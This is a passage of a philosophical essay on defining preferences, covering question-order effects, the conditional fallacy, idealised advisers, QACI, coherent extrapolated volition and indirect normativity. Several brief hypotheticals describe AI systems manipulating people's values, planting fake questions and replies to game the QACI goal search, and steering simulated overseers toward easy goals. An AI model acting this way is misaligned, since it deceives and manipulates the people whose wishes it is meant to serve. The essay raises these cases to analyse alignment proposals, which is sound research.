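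Wang and Busemeyer's model predicts this. It borrows only the mathematics of quantum mechanics, in which the order of measurements also affects the results. An arrow of length 1 represents a person's beliefs. Each question has a "yes" axis and a "no" axis at right angles, and the probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Giving an answer turns the arrow onto that axis. If the "yes" axes of two questions are at an angle θ, someone who has just answered either question has a probability of sin²θ of giving the opposite answer to the other. The proportion of people whose answers differ is therefore sin²θ whichever question comes first.

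For any two yes/no questions A and B, the model implies the *QQ equality* (QQ stands for "quantum question"):

p(A yes, B no) + p(A no, B yes) = p(B yes, A no) + p(B no, A yes),

with A first on the left and B first on the right. It also holds when the arrow has more than two dimensions and an answer corresponds to a plane or a larger space. Let A and B now stand for the operations that project an arrow onto the two "yes" spaces. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A. If A comes first, the probability of giving the same answer twice is the inner product of the arrow S with MS, where

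M = ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA.

Swapping A and B leaves the last expression unchanged, so the probability of two matching answers is the same in both orders, and so is the probability of two different answers.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 70 national surveys with between 651 and 3,006 participants each, and found strong support for it, with some exceptions. When Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, 34 percent of respondents gave different answers about the two players when Rose came first, and 19 percent did when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers explained each player's offence before asking about him, while their derivation assumes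 that only the previous answer changes the person's state. That explanation is fair, but it means the equality may fail whenever an interviewer explains something between questions.

The simplest quantum model, which has two dimensions, does not fit even the Clinton and Gore data. Under this model, people who have called Clinton honest should be as likely to call Gore dishonest as people who have called Clinton dishonest are to call Gore honest. But 20 of 239 people (8 percent) in the first group switched answers, compared with 79 of 208 (38 percent) in the second. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) shows that models with a single axis for each answer must satisfy stricter equations than the QQ equality, and that data can satisfy the QQ equality while violating them. The quantum account therefore needs more dimensions, which make the model more flexible.

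Ordinary probability can also produce the equality. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves this for a model in which people sometimes repeat their first answer. Suppose 50 percent would call Clinton honest and 70 percent would call Gore honest if each came first. At the second question, 40 percent of people repeat their first answer, and the rest answer as if they had not been asked the first. The proportion who call Gore honest when he comes second is then 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 70 = 62 percent, and the proportion for Clinton is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58 percent, much like the real poll. In either order, the proportion who answer the two questions differently is 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 30 percent.

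Kang reports that Wang and colleagues considered and rejected a model of this type. The model predicts that answers shift more when the two first-place ratings are further apart, but the correlation in their data was only 0.04. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* replies that a class of repetition models fits about as well as the quantum model, and that pooling answers from people who differ can lead a researcher to wrongly reject such a model. The equality is a striking regularity, but it can't show which process produces it.

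Memory is a further difficulty for the quantum account. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, argue that people who answer A, then B, then A again will often repeat their first answer. They argue that standard quantum theory cannot explain both this and order effects, because its explanation of order effects implies that answering B makes the answer to A uncertain again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this with 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and concluded that the results supported the quantum account. But according to *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025), some participants changed their answer and others repeated it, so a more general quantum model is needed to explain both.

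The equality does not reveal how people would have answered the second question if it had come first. A pollster who had asked everyone about Clinton first could predict that about 22 percent would call only one of the two men honest if Gore came first, but not that 68 percent would call Gore honest. Vanderbilt University's *The Quantum Question Equality* adds that the equality is unlikely to extend to more than two questions or more than two answers, and a response function has many questions and three answers.

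A researcher can return a computer program to the same state before each question, which would satisfy the rule about first questions. Kang tried two-question sequences on a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and recorded its probabilities for the labels that stood for "yes" and "no". They were close to 0 or 1 in 17 of 18 pairs of questions, and in 7 of 8 when the model played a survey respondent. Changing which label stood for "yes" altered several of the results, so the rule for reading reactions can affect what a researcher finds even when the starting state is always the same.

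### What people do after a question

Questions may also change behaviour. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) cite a study in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14 to 26 percent. Across 116 published tests, they found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which by a common conversion would raise the share of people who do something from 50 to about 61 percent. The effect was larger for students, for easy behaviour and for behaviour that others approve of. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the main explanations, such as the idea that a question brings an existing attitude to mind.

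Later evidence points to a much smaller effect. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations, enough to raise a rate of 50 percent to about 53 percent. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. In the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, the average effect was −0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04. The largest estimate, for flossing, came from two studies with 157 people in total. Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary on *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, had already concluded that the case for using questions to improve public health was limited.

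A typical health questionnaire therefore probably has very little effect on what people do next. That is reassuring for researchers who want averages, but the rule about first questions is still needed. Wood and colleagues mention studies in which a question made people with a negative attitude *less* likely to act, and an average near zero could hide changes in both directions. Even when a question doesn't change what people do, it can change their answers to later questions, as happened with the questions about Clinton and Gore.

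### Questions that create or destroy a preference

We can use this function to state the identification thesis more exactly. A person prefers A to B if and only if Fₜ gives a high probability of "yes" to "Do you prefer A to B?" A defender of the thesis has to choose a speaker, a medium and a threshold. The more serious problem is that a question can affect the preference it asks about, even though the rule about first questions keeps questions from affecting one another.

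A novelist has been writing happily all morning when her husband asks, "Would you rather carry on than have a break?" The interruption ruins her concentration, and she truthfully says "no". She would have given the same answer whenever he asked that morning, so the thesis implies that she never preferred to carry on. She then asks him whether he would prefer a biscuit to nothing. He had not been thinking about food, but the word makes him want one, and he says "yes". The thesis implies that he already wanted a biscuit before she mentioned it.

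The philosopher Robert Shope named this mistake the *conditional fallacy* in 1978. Someone commits it by defining a state as what would happen under some condition, when meeting that condition would create or destroy the state.

In 1994, C. B. Martin gave a physical counterexample to the plausible idea that a wire is live if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. He imagined a device, the *electro-fink*, that detects the touch and instantly makes a dead wire live. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, yet the untouched wire is dead. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead at a touch. Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if the circumstances that ought to bring it out would remove it first, as with the novelist's wish to go on writing.

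Lewis proposed a repair in 1997. Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus if it has some intrinsic property B that would, together with the stimulus, cause the response if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept B for long enough. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings. A live wire has such a property even with the electro-fink attached, but a dead wire doesn't, because the device that would make it live is outside the wire.

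The repair helps with the novelist. Although she would in fact have said "no", she was disposed to say "yes", because her absorption in her work would have led her to say it if it had lasted while she answered. But this repair already abandons the identification thesis, which relies on what she would in fact say.

Lewis's repair works less well for her husband, because what corresponds to the electro-fink is inside him. He stays suggestible while he answers, and his suggestibility and the question together cause the "yes", so he counts as disposed to say "yes" on Lewis's definition too. By the same reasoning, the novelist's distractibility gives her a disposition to say "no" as well as her disposition to say "yes". We could get the right results by counting absorption and hunger and ignoring distractibility and suggestibility, but only because we already know which of these states bear on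 what the two of them want. Lewis's repair also doesn't help with the polite guest, who still wants the last slice while he refuses it. These problems don't affect the evidential reading.

### Armstrong's one-step hypotheticals

Armstrong has also proposed a map from questions to thoughts instead of words. This map would supply the pictures and judgements in his partial preferences. A *one-step hypothetical* is a short event, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television, that would lead a person to picture a situation and judge it, whether or not they say anything.

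The picture is a mental model with a few variables, such as who cooks and who sits at the table, and it leaves everything else open. The judgement is a number J(x, y) for a pair of situations in that model. It is positive if the person thinks x is better than y and negative if they think x is worse. Its size represents how large the difference is, and J(y, x) = −J(x, y). Most pairs get no number, because the person isn't thinking about them. Another function links each pictured situation to the possible worlds that fit it.

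In October the sister's question would produce a model without the father, and perhaps J(visit, home) = 4. In December the model would include him, and J(visit while he eats alone, home with him) might be −6. Armstrong's map treats these as judgements about different pairs of situations, so they don't contradict each other, whereas a list of the woman's yes/no answers would make it look as if she had contradicted herself.

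Armstrong requires the event to be brief and to be the first of its kind within some period, such as a week. Otherwise an AI that used the method could change a person's values under the pretense of learning them. But he allows questions about matters the person has never considered, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if explorers found a living tribe. A reader asked whether such a question reveals a hidden preference or forces the person to make one up, and Armstrong expected some of each. Recording thoughts doesn't protect the novelist either, because the interruption ruins her concentration before she can judge anything.

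In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines asking someone, at different times and in different words, what they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary widely around an average of about 5.5. They differ between morning, midday and evening, and also depend on whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. The investigator could give extra weight to the evening answers, which are fewer, raising the average slightly. She could also consider which time of day best represents the person, and whether their fondness for handmade things is strong or fleeting.

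She can't collect all these answers in practice. Armstrong thinks she could ask one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and spoiled the remaining answers. He proposes learning the patterns from how the person values other things. Suppose this person bids 1 below their average in the morning and adds 2 for anything described as "handmade". From a single morning bid of 6 for the "handmade" violin, she can estimate a typical value of 7 with the word and 5 without it, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which value she should use.

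The response function's rule about first questions ensures that all its values describe the same person in the same state. It does not require first answers to be the best ones. The person may not have thought much in that state, and since people's opinions usually improve as they think, later answers may be better.

### Replacing a file

Leake and Persson, who work on AI alignment at an organisation called Orthogonal, start from physics. Their construction, the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI), is meant to give an AI a mathematically defined goal that depends on what people would answer. Imagine that a researcher opens a file on Monday, thinks about it and saves a reply on Friday. The Monday file contains some long string of bits. QACI defines what the Friday file would have contained if the Monday file had held a different string, such as a question in English. It does so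 in four steps:

1. Take a set of possible states of the world, a probability distribution over how the universe might have begun, and a rule that gives the probabilities of later states for each beginning.
2. Search for a pair of programs that can find the Monday string. The first splits a state of the world into the string and everything else, and the second puts them back together.
3. Use the second program to combine everything else with a new string of the same length.
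4. Search the states that follow for a reply with a valid signature, a code computed from the reply and the new question together.

The signature makes it possible to identify a reply without knowing in advance what it will be. The output is a set of weights on possible replies, which we can turn into probabilities. Simple and fast programs get more weight, as do changed worlds that share more of their past with the original. This preference for a shared past resembles Lewis's idea of nearness. Each question starts from the same Monday, so no question can affect the answer to another.

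The hardest part is finding the string. Suppose the whole world consisted of six bits, 110110, and the string were 11. It occurs in the first two places and again in the fourth and fifth, so replacing it with 00 could produce either 000110 or 110000. A very long string will not recur by accident, but computers make copies of files. If the programs find a backup, the replacement changes the backup and the researcher still reads the original. The signature should expose this error, as long as her computer signs with the string it actually received. But a search program that computed signatures itself could "find" a reply that nobody wrote, and Leake and Persson say they may later need a more formal way to rule this out.

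An AI whose goal depended on the reply might also plant copies deliberately, filling its surroundings with easy-to-find fake questions and convenient replies. QACI therefore uses two large records of the world, one from before the question and one from after it but before the AI starts. The search must place the question between them. It favours the matching states with the greatest weight, which Leake and Persson intend to be those closest in time.

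### How much physics settles

In 2009 the realist called it trivial to formalise the answers a person would give, if one starts from physics. QACI bears him out on the step that looks hardest. Given a complete state of the world and its laws, the probabilities of later states follow, and nobody needs a theory of how the researcher understands English. (No computer could carry out the calculation, but he was talking about definitions.)

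Most of QACI's construction is devoted to the other steps, and calling those "trivial" is an exaggeration. Nothing in the laws of physics identifies some atoms as a question and others as a reply. Leake and Persson can identify them only because a file has a definite length and definite bits, and even then they need assumptions about simplicity, running time and shared history. A telephone call to the woman is harder to identify because it has no fixed length and no signature. Armstrong's map is harder still, because it requires knowing which pattern in her brain is a picture of her father's dinner.

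These problems are at least about identifying events. An engineer can check which file the researcher opened without knowing what would be good for her, so the realist was right that this is easier than defining a correct answer. He also said the task would need a tool for turning complete states of the world into questions people can read, and neither formalism includes one. Armstrong's person pictures a few variables and the researcher reads a file of fixed length, so even a perfect record of their reactions would contain no reaction to a whole history.

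## From the answer a person would give to the correct answer

Even a complete response function for the woman deciding about Christmas would not mark any of her answers as mistakes. It would include her "yes" in October, her "no" in December, and whatever she would say to be polite or to end a phone call, all as entries of the same kind.

In arithmetic, an answer can be correct even if nobody would give it. A schoolboy asked to multiply two 100-digit numbers would say "I don't know", but the product still exists. Similarly, if somebody read the woman two strategies with 1,024 instructions each and asked which she preferred, she would lose track long before the end, and the function would record only her confusion.

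If such questions have correct answers, something other than her actual reactions must make them correct. Most accounts of this rely on *idealisation*, which replaces a person's actual judgement with the one they would reach under better conditions. The accounts differ on which conditions are better and whose judgement counts.

### The informed self and the adviser

In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing desires with a method he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person brings the relevant facts to mind repeatedly and vividly, while nobody praises, blames or argues about values. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment. The engineer, for example, may be reluctant to go abroad because his cousin was lonely in Oslo. His reluctance fails the test if it would fade once he had pictured often enough that his cousin worked nights and spoke no Norwegian.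 The test relies on what the engineer himself would want for himself after the treatment.

But an engineer who already knew everything about life in Copenhagen would not want to spend a trial week there, although a trial week might be wise for the real engineer. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by making the informed self an adviser. On his account, what is good for a person is what he would want his actual self to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error. Railton imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

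Norlin (1995) adds that, in such theories, the adviser must imagine the possible lives as well as understand them intellectually. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that these theories are appealing because a person might wonder why she should care about her own good if it did not depend on something in her. That something can be a motivation she does not yet have but would have if she were informed. For example, in October the woman would have wanted to stay at home if somebody had mentioned her father.

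Brandt and Railton were defining what is good *for* a person, which can differ from what that person prefers. The woman may know that a rest at her sister's would do her good and still correctly say that she would rather keep her father company. To define preference, we have to ask her adviser about everything she cares about, including how her father's evening goes.

We also have to decide whether the adviser's verdict detects the relevant fact or *constitutes* it. If the verdict detects the fact, the fact would be the same without it, just as a temperature would be the same without a thermometer. According to *Against Utilitarianism*, an online post about the philosopher David Sobel's work, typical defenders of idealisation think that the ideal response constitutes the fact. They therefore don't have to say what the adviser detects, but they also can't choose the adviser's qualities by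 checking which advisers get the right answers.

### Everybody's wishes, or one person's long deliberation

Researchers who worry about very powerful AI took up these theories because it would be dangerous for such an AI to pursue people's actual desires. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a machine built to satisfy as many human desires as possible. Since people's preferences are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, the machine might best achieve its goal by rewiring everybody to want nothing except to lie quietly on the ground. They recommend theories of ideal preference as a more promising starting point.

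The best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. It concerns what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so he would choose box B if he knew more. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

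He also listed ways the extrapolation could go wrong for a single person. *Spread* is how much the result could vary, *muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The woman's December answer is a short distance from her October one, because one sentence about her father would explain it.

*Indirect normativity* means specifying what an AI should value by describing a process that would determine it, instead of describing the values themselves. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, bases this process on one person instead of all humanity. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* identifies its two main ingredients as a mathematical model of a single human brain and a specified environment for it. The environment gives the simulated person enormous computing power and as much time as they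 want. They could study philosophy for ten thousand years, argue with copies of themselves, or build a society of advisers. The AI's goal is whatever they finally settle on.

The AI can reason about the likely outcome of this simulation without running it, just as we can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. Even a poorly informed AI might infer that the simulated person would not want it to destroy the world's libraries. QACI has a similar aim but starts from a file that a researcher reads and answers, which avoids modelling a brain.

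The proposal might fail if the person is foolish or cruel, because unlimited time might not make them wise, and nobody knows how sensible they have to be at the start. If the simulated people tried to predict the AI, or asked it for advice, the AI might influence them to choose a goal that was easy to achieve. Keeping the AI's messages out of the simulation would prevent the most direct form of this influence. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution to controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

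All of these accounts help with questions that are too long for the woman, since an idealised version of her could read all 1,024 instructions. The accounts may not require comparing whole histories. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers having his idealised self rate each available action instead of each way the whole world could turn out, but he leaves open whether this would be a satisfactory substitute.

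### A preference as a definition

Under these proposals, a correct answer can exist even if nobody has worked it out. Vladimir Nesov's *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010) describes an agent that can pursue something defined but not yet worked out. The agent's action A and the resulting utility U are each a single value defined by its own set of axioms. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if A = 1, then U = 1000". When its time runs out, it performs the action for which it has proved the highest utility. Nesov calls the axioms that define U the agent's *preference*.

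For example, suppose the agent can choose 1 or 2. Its axioms set U at 10 if it chooses 1 and the tenth decimal of π is odd, or if it chooses 2 and that decimal is even, and at 0 otherwise. The agent calculates that the tenth decimal is 5, proves that choosing 1 leads to 10 and choosing 2 leads to 0, and chooses 1. If we replace the tenth decimal with one too far along for any computer to reach, there is still a correct choice, but the agent has to act before it can prove which it is. It may choose the option that leads to 0, which is an error by the standard of its own preference. An observer who defined the agent's preference by its choices would miss this error.

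In Nesov's account, the definition of U matters as well as its value. If the agent chooses 1, then U is 10, but the axiom "U = 10" alone would give it no reason to choose either way. The agent has to derive how its utility depends on its action. *Ambient decision theory* describes the general approach as emphasising how an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition picks out.

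The agent must also avoid finding out what it will do while it is still deliberating, because predicting its choice can't replace choosing. Suppose it proved early that A = 2. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the agent could then prove "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000". It would choose 1 to get the million, contradicting its proof that A = 2.

This account resolves one of the sceptic's doubts by explaining how a coherent agent could have a preference that it cannot fully consult. But it does not specify which axioms describe the woman. We could define U by describing Christiano's simulation, but the correctness of that definition would again depend on whether the simulation is the right one.

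### Comparing lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because of how one person would have to acquire the information. The adviser has to know what each life would be like for the person living it, and he can't learn that by reading about it. Suppose the engineer's adviser lives for twenty years in Copenhagen and then for twenty years in Leeds. He will experience Leeds as a man who misses Copenhagen or is glad to have left it, whereas the actual engineer would experience it as someone who had never gone away.

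Sobel considers making the adviser forget each life before he starts the next, then giving back all the memories at the end. The adviser would then experience each life as its owner would. But when he compares the lives, he remembers perhaps a hundred first loves, each of which was the only one at the time, and we have no reason to expect him to give each its proper weight. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that the limitations an idealisation removes help to shape how we value anything. The engineer's friendships matter to him partly because his evenings are limited, so an adviser with unlimited evenings might not understand why they give him a reason to stay in Leeds.

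Another difficulty is that the choice changes the person. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how we could compare a religious life with a secular one, or a life in the arts with a life in business, when each would make us into somebody who loved and hated different things. She doubts that anyone could judge these lives from a viewpoint that belongs to none of the people we might become. An adviser with a religious temperament will appreciate the religious life better, one with a worldly temperament will appreciate the secular life better, and one with no temperament may not appreciate either.

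A defender can reply that the adviser could be many informed versions of the engineer instead of one, who learned about the lives in different ways and have somewhat different temperaments. If all of them recommend Copenhagen, that is his correct answer. If some recommend Copenhagen and others Leeds, neither life ranks above the other for him. The ranking is then incomplete, as it can be under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but only where the comparison depends on which version makes it.

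The objections also count much more against *full* information than against better information. One fact about the woman's father was enough to show what was wrong with the October "yes", and she could take it in without living a hundred lives or becoming somebody else.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* suggests a more radical response, which is to judge how good a life is for someone by how they would feel about it while leading it, rather than by their preferences between lives. Suppose that in Copenhagen the engineer would rate his life there at 6 and the life he could have had in Leeds at 3, while in Leeds he would rate Leeds at 8 and Copenhagen at 2. He would prefer whichever life he was leading, so his preferences can't determine which is better for him. This view ignores the 3 and the 2, because they concern lives he isn't leading, and compares the 6 with the 8, so Leeds is better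 for him. That may be a good account of well-being, but it requires a common scale for his feelings in both lives, even though he would be a rather different person in each, and it is no longer an account of what he prefers.

### Why the adviser's word should count

Rosati has another objection, which would apply even if the adviser could compare every life. A person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and it isn't clear why the engineer should defer to somebody whose concerns have changed so much. His ideal of the kind of man he wants to be, such as one who keeps his promises to his family, may also conflict with many of his present motives. Rosati argues that the theories cannot deal properly with questions about what kind of person to be, because they identify a person with his current set of motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that such ideals are among a person's motives,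 so an adviser who starts from all of the engineer's motives will start from his ideals too.

That reply partly works, but it doesn't ensure that the engineer would still hold his ideal after idealisation. Full information might convince him that keeping promises matters less than he thought. He wants to know whether he would then have corrected a mistake or lost something he cared about.

In Sobel's most alarming version of the worry, the adviser might see an ordinary human life much as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the engineer would be better off dead. Railton's wording gives some protection, because his adviser has to say what he would want for himself if he were about to take the engineer's place. But this only changes the question, and a sufficiently superior adviser might still prefer death.

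### The choice of conditions

Some idealisations seem to need no defence. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy but does not know that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew the truth, he would not pursue what he wants in a way that cannot work. Carlsmith suspects that idealisation gets much of its appeal from cases like this. In most theories, idealisation is also meant to resolve conflicts between a person's desires and principles, which information alone may not do.

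One of his examples is a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now sees the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would see it as an insight. Being fully informed presumably involves having read it. If a correct answer is what she would think after idealisation, we have to decide whether idealisation includes reading the novel before we can ask which view is right.

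Other conditions raise the same problem. People who say that we should judge calmly and with vivid imagination are recommending a way of deciding, and somebody might prefer to decide in the heat of the moment. We can't defend calm by saying that calm people make fewer errors, as we can in arithmetic, because here the conditions are supposed to determine what counts as an error.

The natural solution is to let people choose the conditions under which they judge. If the woman trusts her judgement after a night's sleep more than her judgement on the telephone, we use her judgement after sleep. But people can be as undecided about how to reflect as about what to do. Carlsmith also doubts that people's attitudes about reflection should automatically overrule their other attitudes. Someone may want a colleague to fail and also wish not to want this. We usually side with the wish, but both desires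 are hers. If her views on reflection could never be wrong, she couldn't reject a method of reflection she had chosen, even after discovering that it would make her stop loving her children.

A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* raises the related worry that people's moral views may depend heavily on the competition for status around them. Some people's surroundings may make them want to freeze those views and refuse all further reflection. Anyone who respects that choice will never find out what they would have thought after more reflection.

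Using the method that a person *would* choose after being idealised is circular unless we already know how to idealise them. Requiring only that the resulting person approve of the method doesn't help, because a cult that brainwashes its members can easily make them approve of brainwashing. If we check each step by asking further idealised versions of the person, someone can always demand more checking. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and finds no reason not to use a hundred copies or a billion years.

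The philosopher Michael Smith offers a way to reduce this dependence on our own values. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that reasons depend on what people would want if they were fully rational. Thirty years later, his *Rethinking the Moral Problem* gives up the book's answer to whether we can criticise desires for things we want for their own sake, and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, develops an approach to ethics of this kind, with two moral principles that have to be weighed against each other. If he is right, some standards for the ideal self apply to everybody who acts, whatever they value. The two principles could rule out cruelty, but they would rarely determine whether an engineer should prefer Copenhagen to Leeds.

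### Two orders of argument

Even if everybody agreed on the information and the method, the order in which a person considered things might change the result. Suppose the woman is deciding whether her father should move in with her or stay in his own flat round the corner. One argument is that he might fall in the night and lie there until morning. The other is that he prizes his independence and would hate to have his daughter look after him.

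If she thinks of the fall first, she starts to picture him in her spare room, and the talk of independence then sounds like an excuse for not having him. If she thinks of his independence first, she starts to see the flat as the thing that keeps him going, and the talk of falls sounds like fussing. We can represent this by a score that starts at 0, with positive numbers in favour of his moving in. The risk of a fall is worth +4 and his independence −4, but an argument gets only half its weight when it goes against the way she is already leaning:

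| Order | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Fall, then independence | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Independence, then fall | −4 | −4 + 2 = −2 |

She has considered the same two arguments in both cases but reaches opposite verdicts. Thinking for longer doesn't help. If she goes through both arguments again, in either order, she moves to 4 in the first case and to −4 in the second. Each further round widens the gap, and in both cases she becomes more confident that she has thought the matter through.

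Evidence about facts need not work like this. Suppose she wants to know whether her father has already fallen and is hiding it. She starts with even odds, then finds a bruise, which is four times as likely if he has fallen, and a tidy flat, which is half as likely if he has. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies the odds by 4 and by 1/2, and gets odds of 2 to 1 whichever she notices first.

A defender of idealisation may say that halving the weight of opposing arguments is a bias that an ideal self would not have, so both orders would lead to 0. But letting one consideration change the force of another isn't always a bias. A person who has just understood why a promise matters may be right to give less weight to the inconvenience of keeping it. In the bruise example, we can check other cases to see how often fathers who have fallen have bruises. Carlsmith argues that no similar check exists for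 the weight of independence if there is no truth about it apart from what she would conclude.

He expects that real differences could be much larger, since the books people read and the friends they make often change what they care about. Nobody can test this on fully informed people. Most orders of reflection might still lead the woman to the same view once she had considered enough, and the example may be misleading because it has only two arguments.

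### When the ideal selves disagree

If the differences persist, a defender can accept that preference is partly indeterminate. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, but some men are certainly bald. Similarly, we can say the woman prefers A to B if every acceptable way of idealising her leads her to prefer A. Suppose a hundred versions of her have reflected in different orders. All hundred would rather stay at home at Christmas than leave her father to eat alone, but 55 would have him move in with her and 45 would not. On this view, the October "yes" was a mistake, and the question about the spare room has no correct answer.

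This rule can't produce loops as long as each version has a transitive ranking, because if everyone ranks A over B and B over C, everyone ranks A over C. But it may leave many pairs unranked, and filling the gaps by majority vote can create loops. Suppose the man planning his holiday has three ideal selves. One ranks the seaside first, then the mountains, then the city. Another ranks the mountains first, then the city, then the seaside. The third ranks the city first, then the seaside, then the mountains. By two votes to one, they prefer the seaside to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the seaside, which is the loop that the idealisation was supposed to repair.

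This indeterminacy matters less to someone who only wants a good result. They could let any of the hundred versions decide, provided none would do anything dreadful. Yudkowsky's advice to act only where extrapolated wishes agree is more cautious, but it works only if they agree on enough to be useful. Neither policy gives a correct answer where the versions differ.

Others do not appeal to an ideal self and hold that an answer need only match the person's own stable, considered judgement. She reaches that judgement through a process philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, in which she adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit each other. The woman's "no" in December is correct if she still stands by it after facing the objections she can think of. The great advantage of this view is that she can do this herself, without having to trust an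 ideal self she would not recognise.

However, a judgement can be stable because nothing has disturbed it. If nobody had mentioned her father, and she had thought carefully about everything else, the October "yes" might have lasted until she reached her sister's door. Anyone who still calls it a mistake is appealing to what she would have thought if reminded, which is already a modest idealisation. So the dispute is largely about how far to idealise. She would recognise a reminder about her father as relevant at once, whereas a thousand years of argument with her own copies might change what she recognises as relevant.

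Carlsmith ends with a different view, that ideal selves are advisers whose authority depends on whether we choose to give it to them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. Even a fully informed person who wonders what to do cannot settle the question by asking what a fully informed version of herself would do, since she is that version and still has to decide. Nesov's agent is in a similar position when it has to choose without first proving what it will choose.

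On this view, when the woman finally decides about the spare room, she may be settling what she prefers instead of discovering it. This is close to Slovic's view that questions lead people to construct preferences, and it means the sceptic is right about some cases. But in other cases she can still be wrong. If she decides that her father should move in because she thinks he has asked to, and he has not, her answer is mistaken and choosing it does not make it correct.
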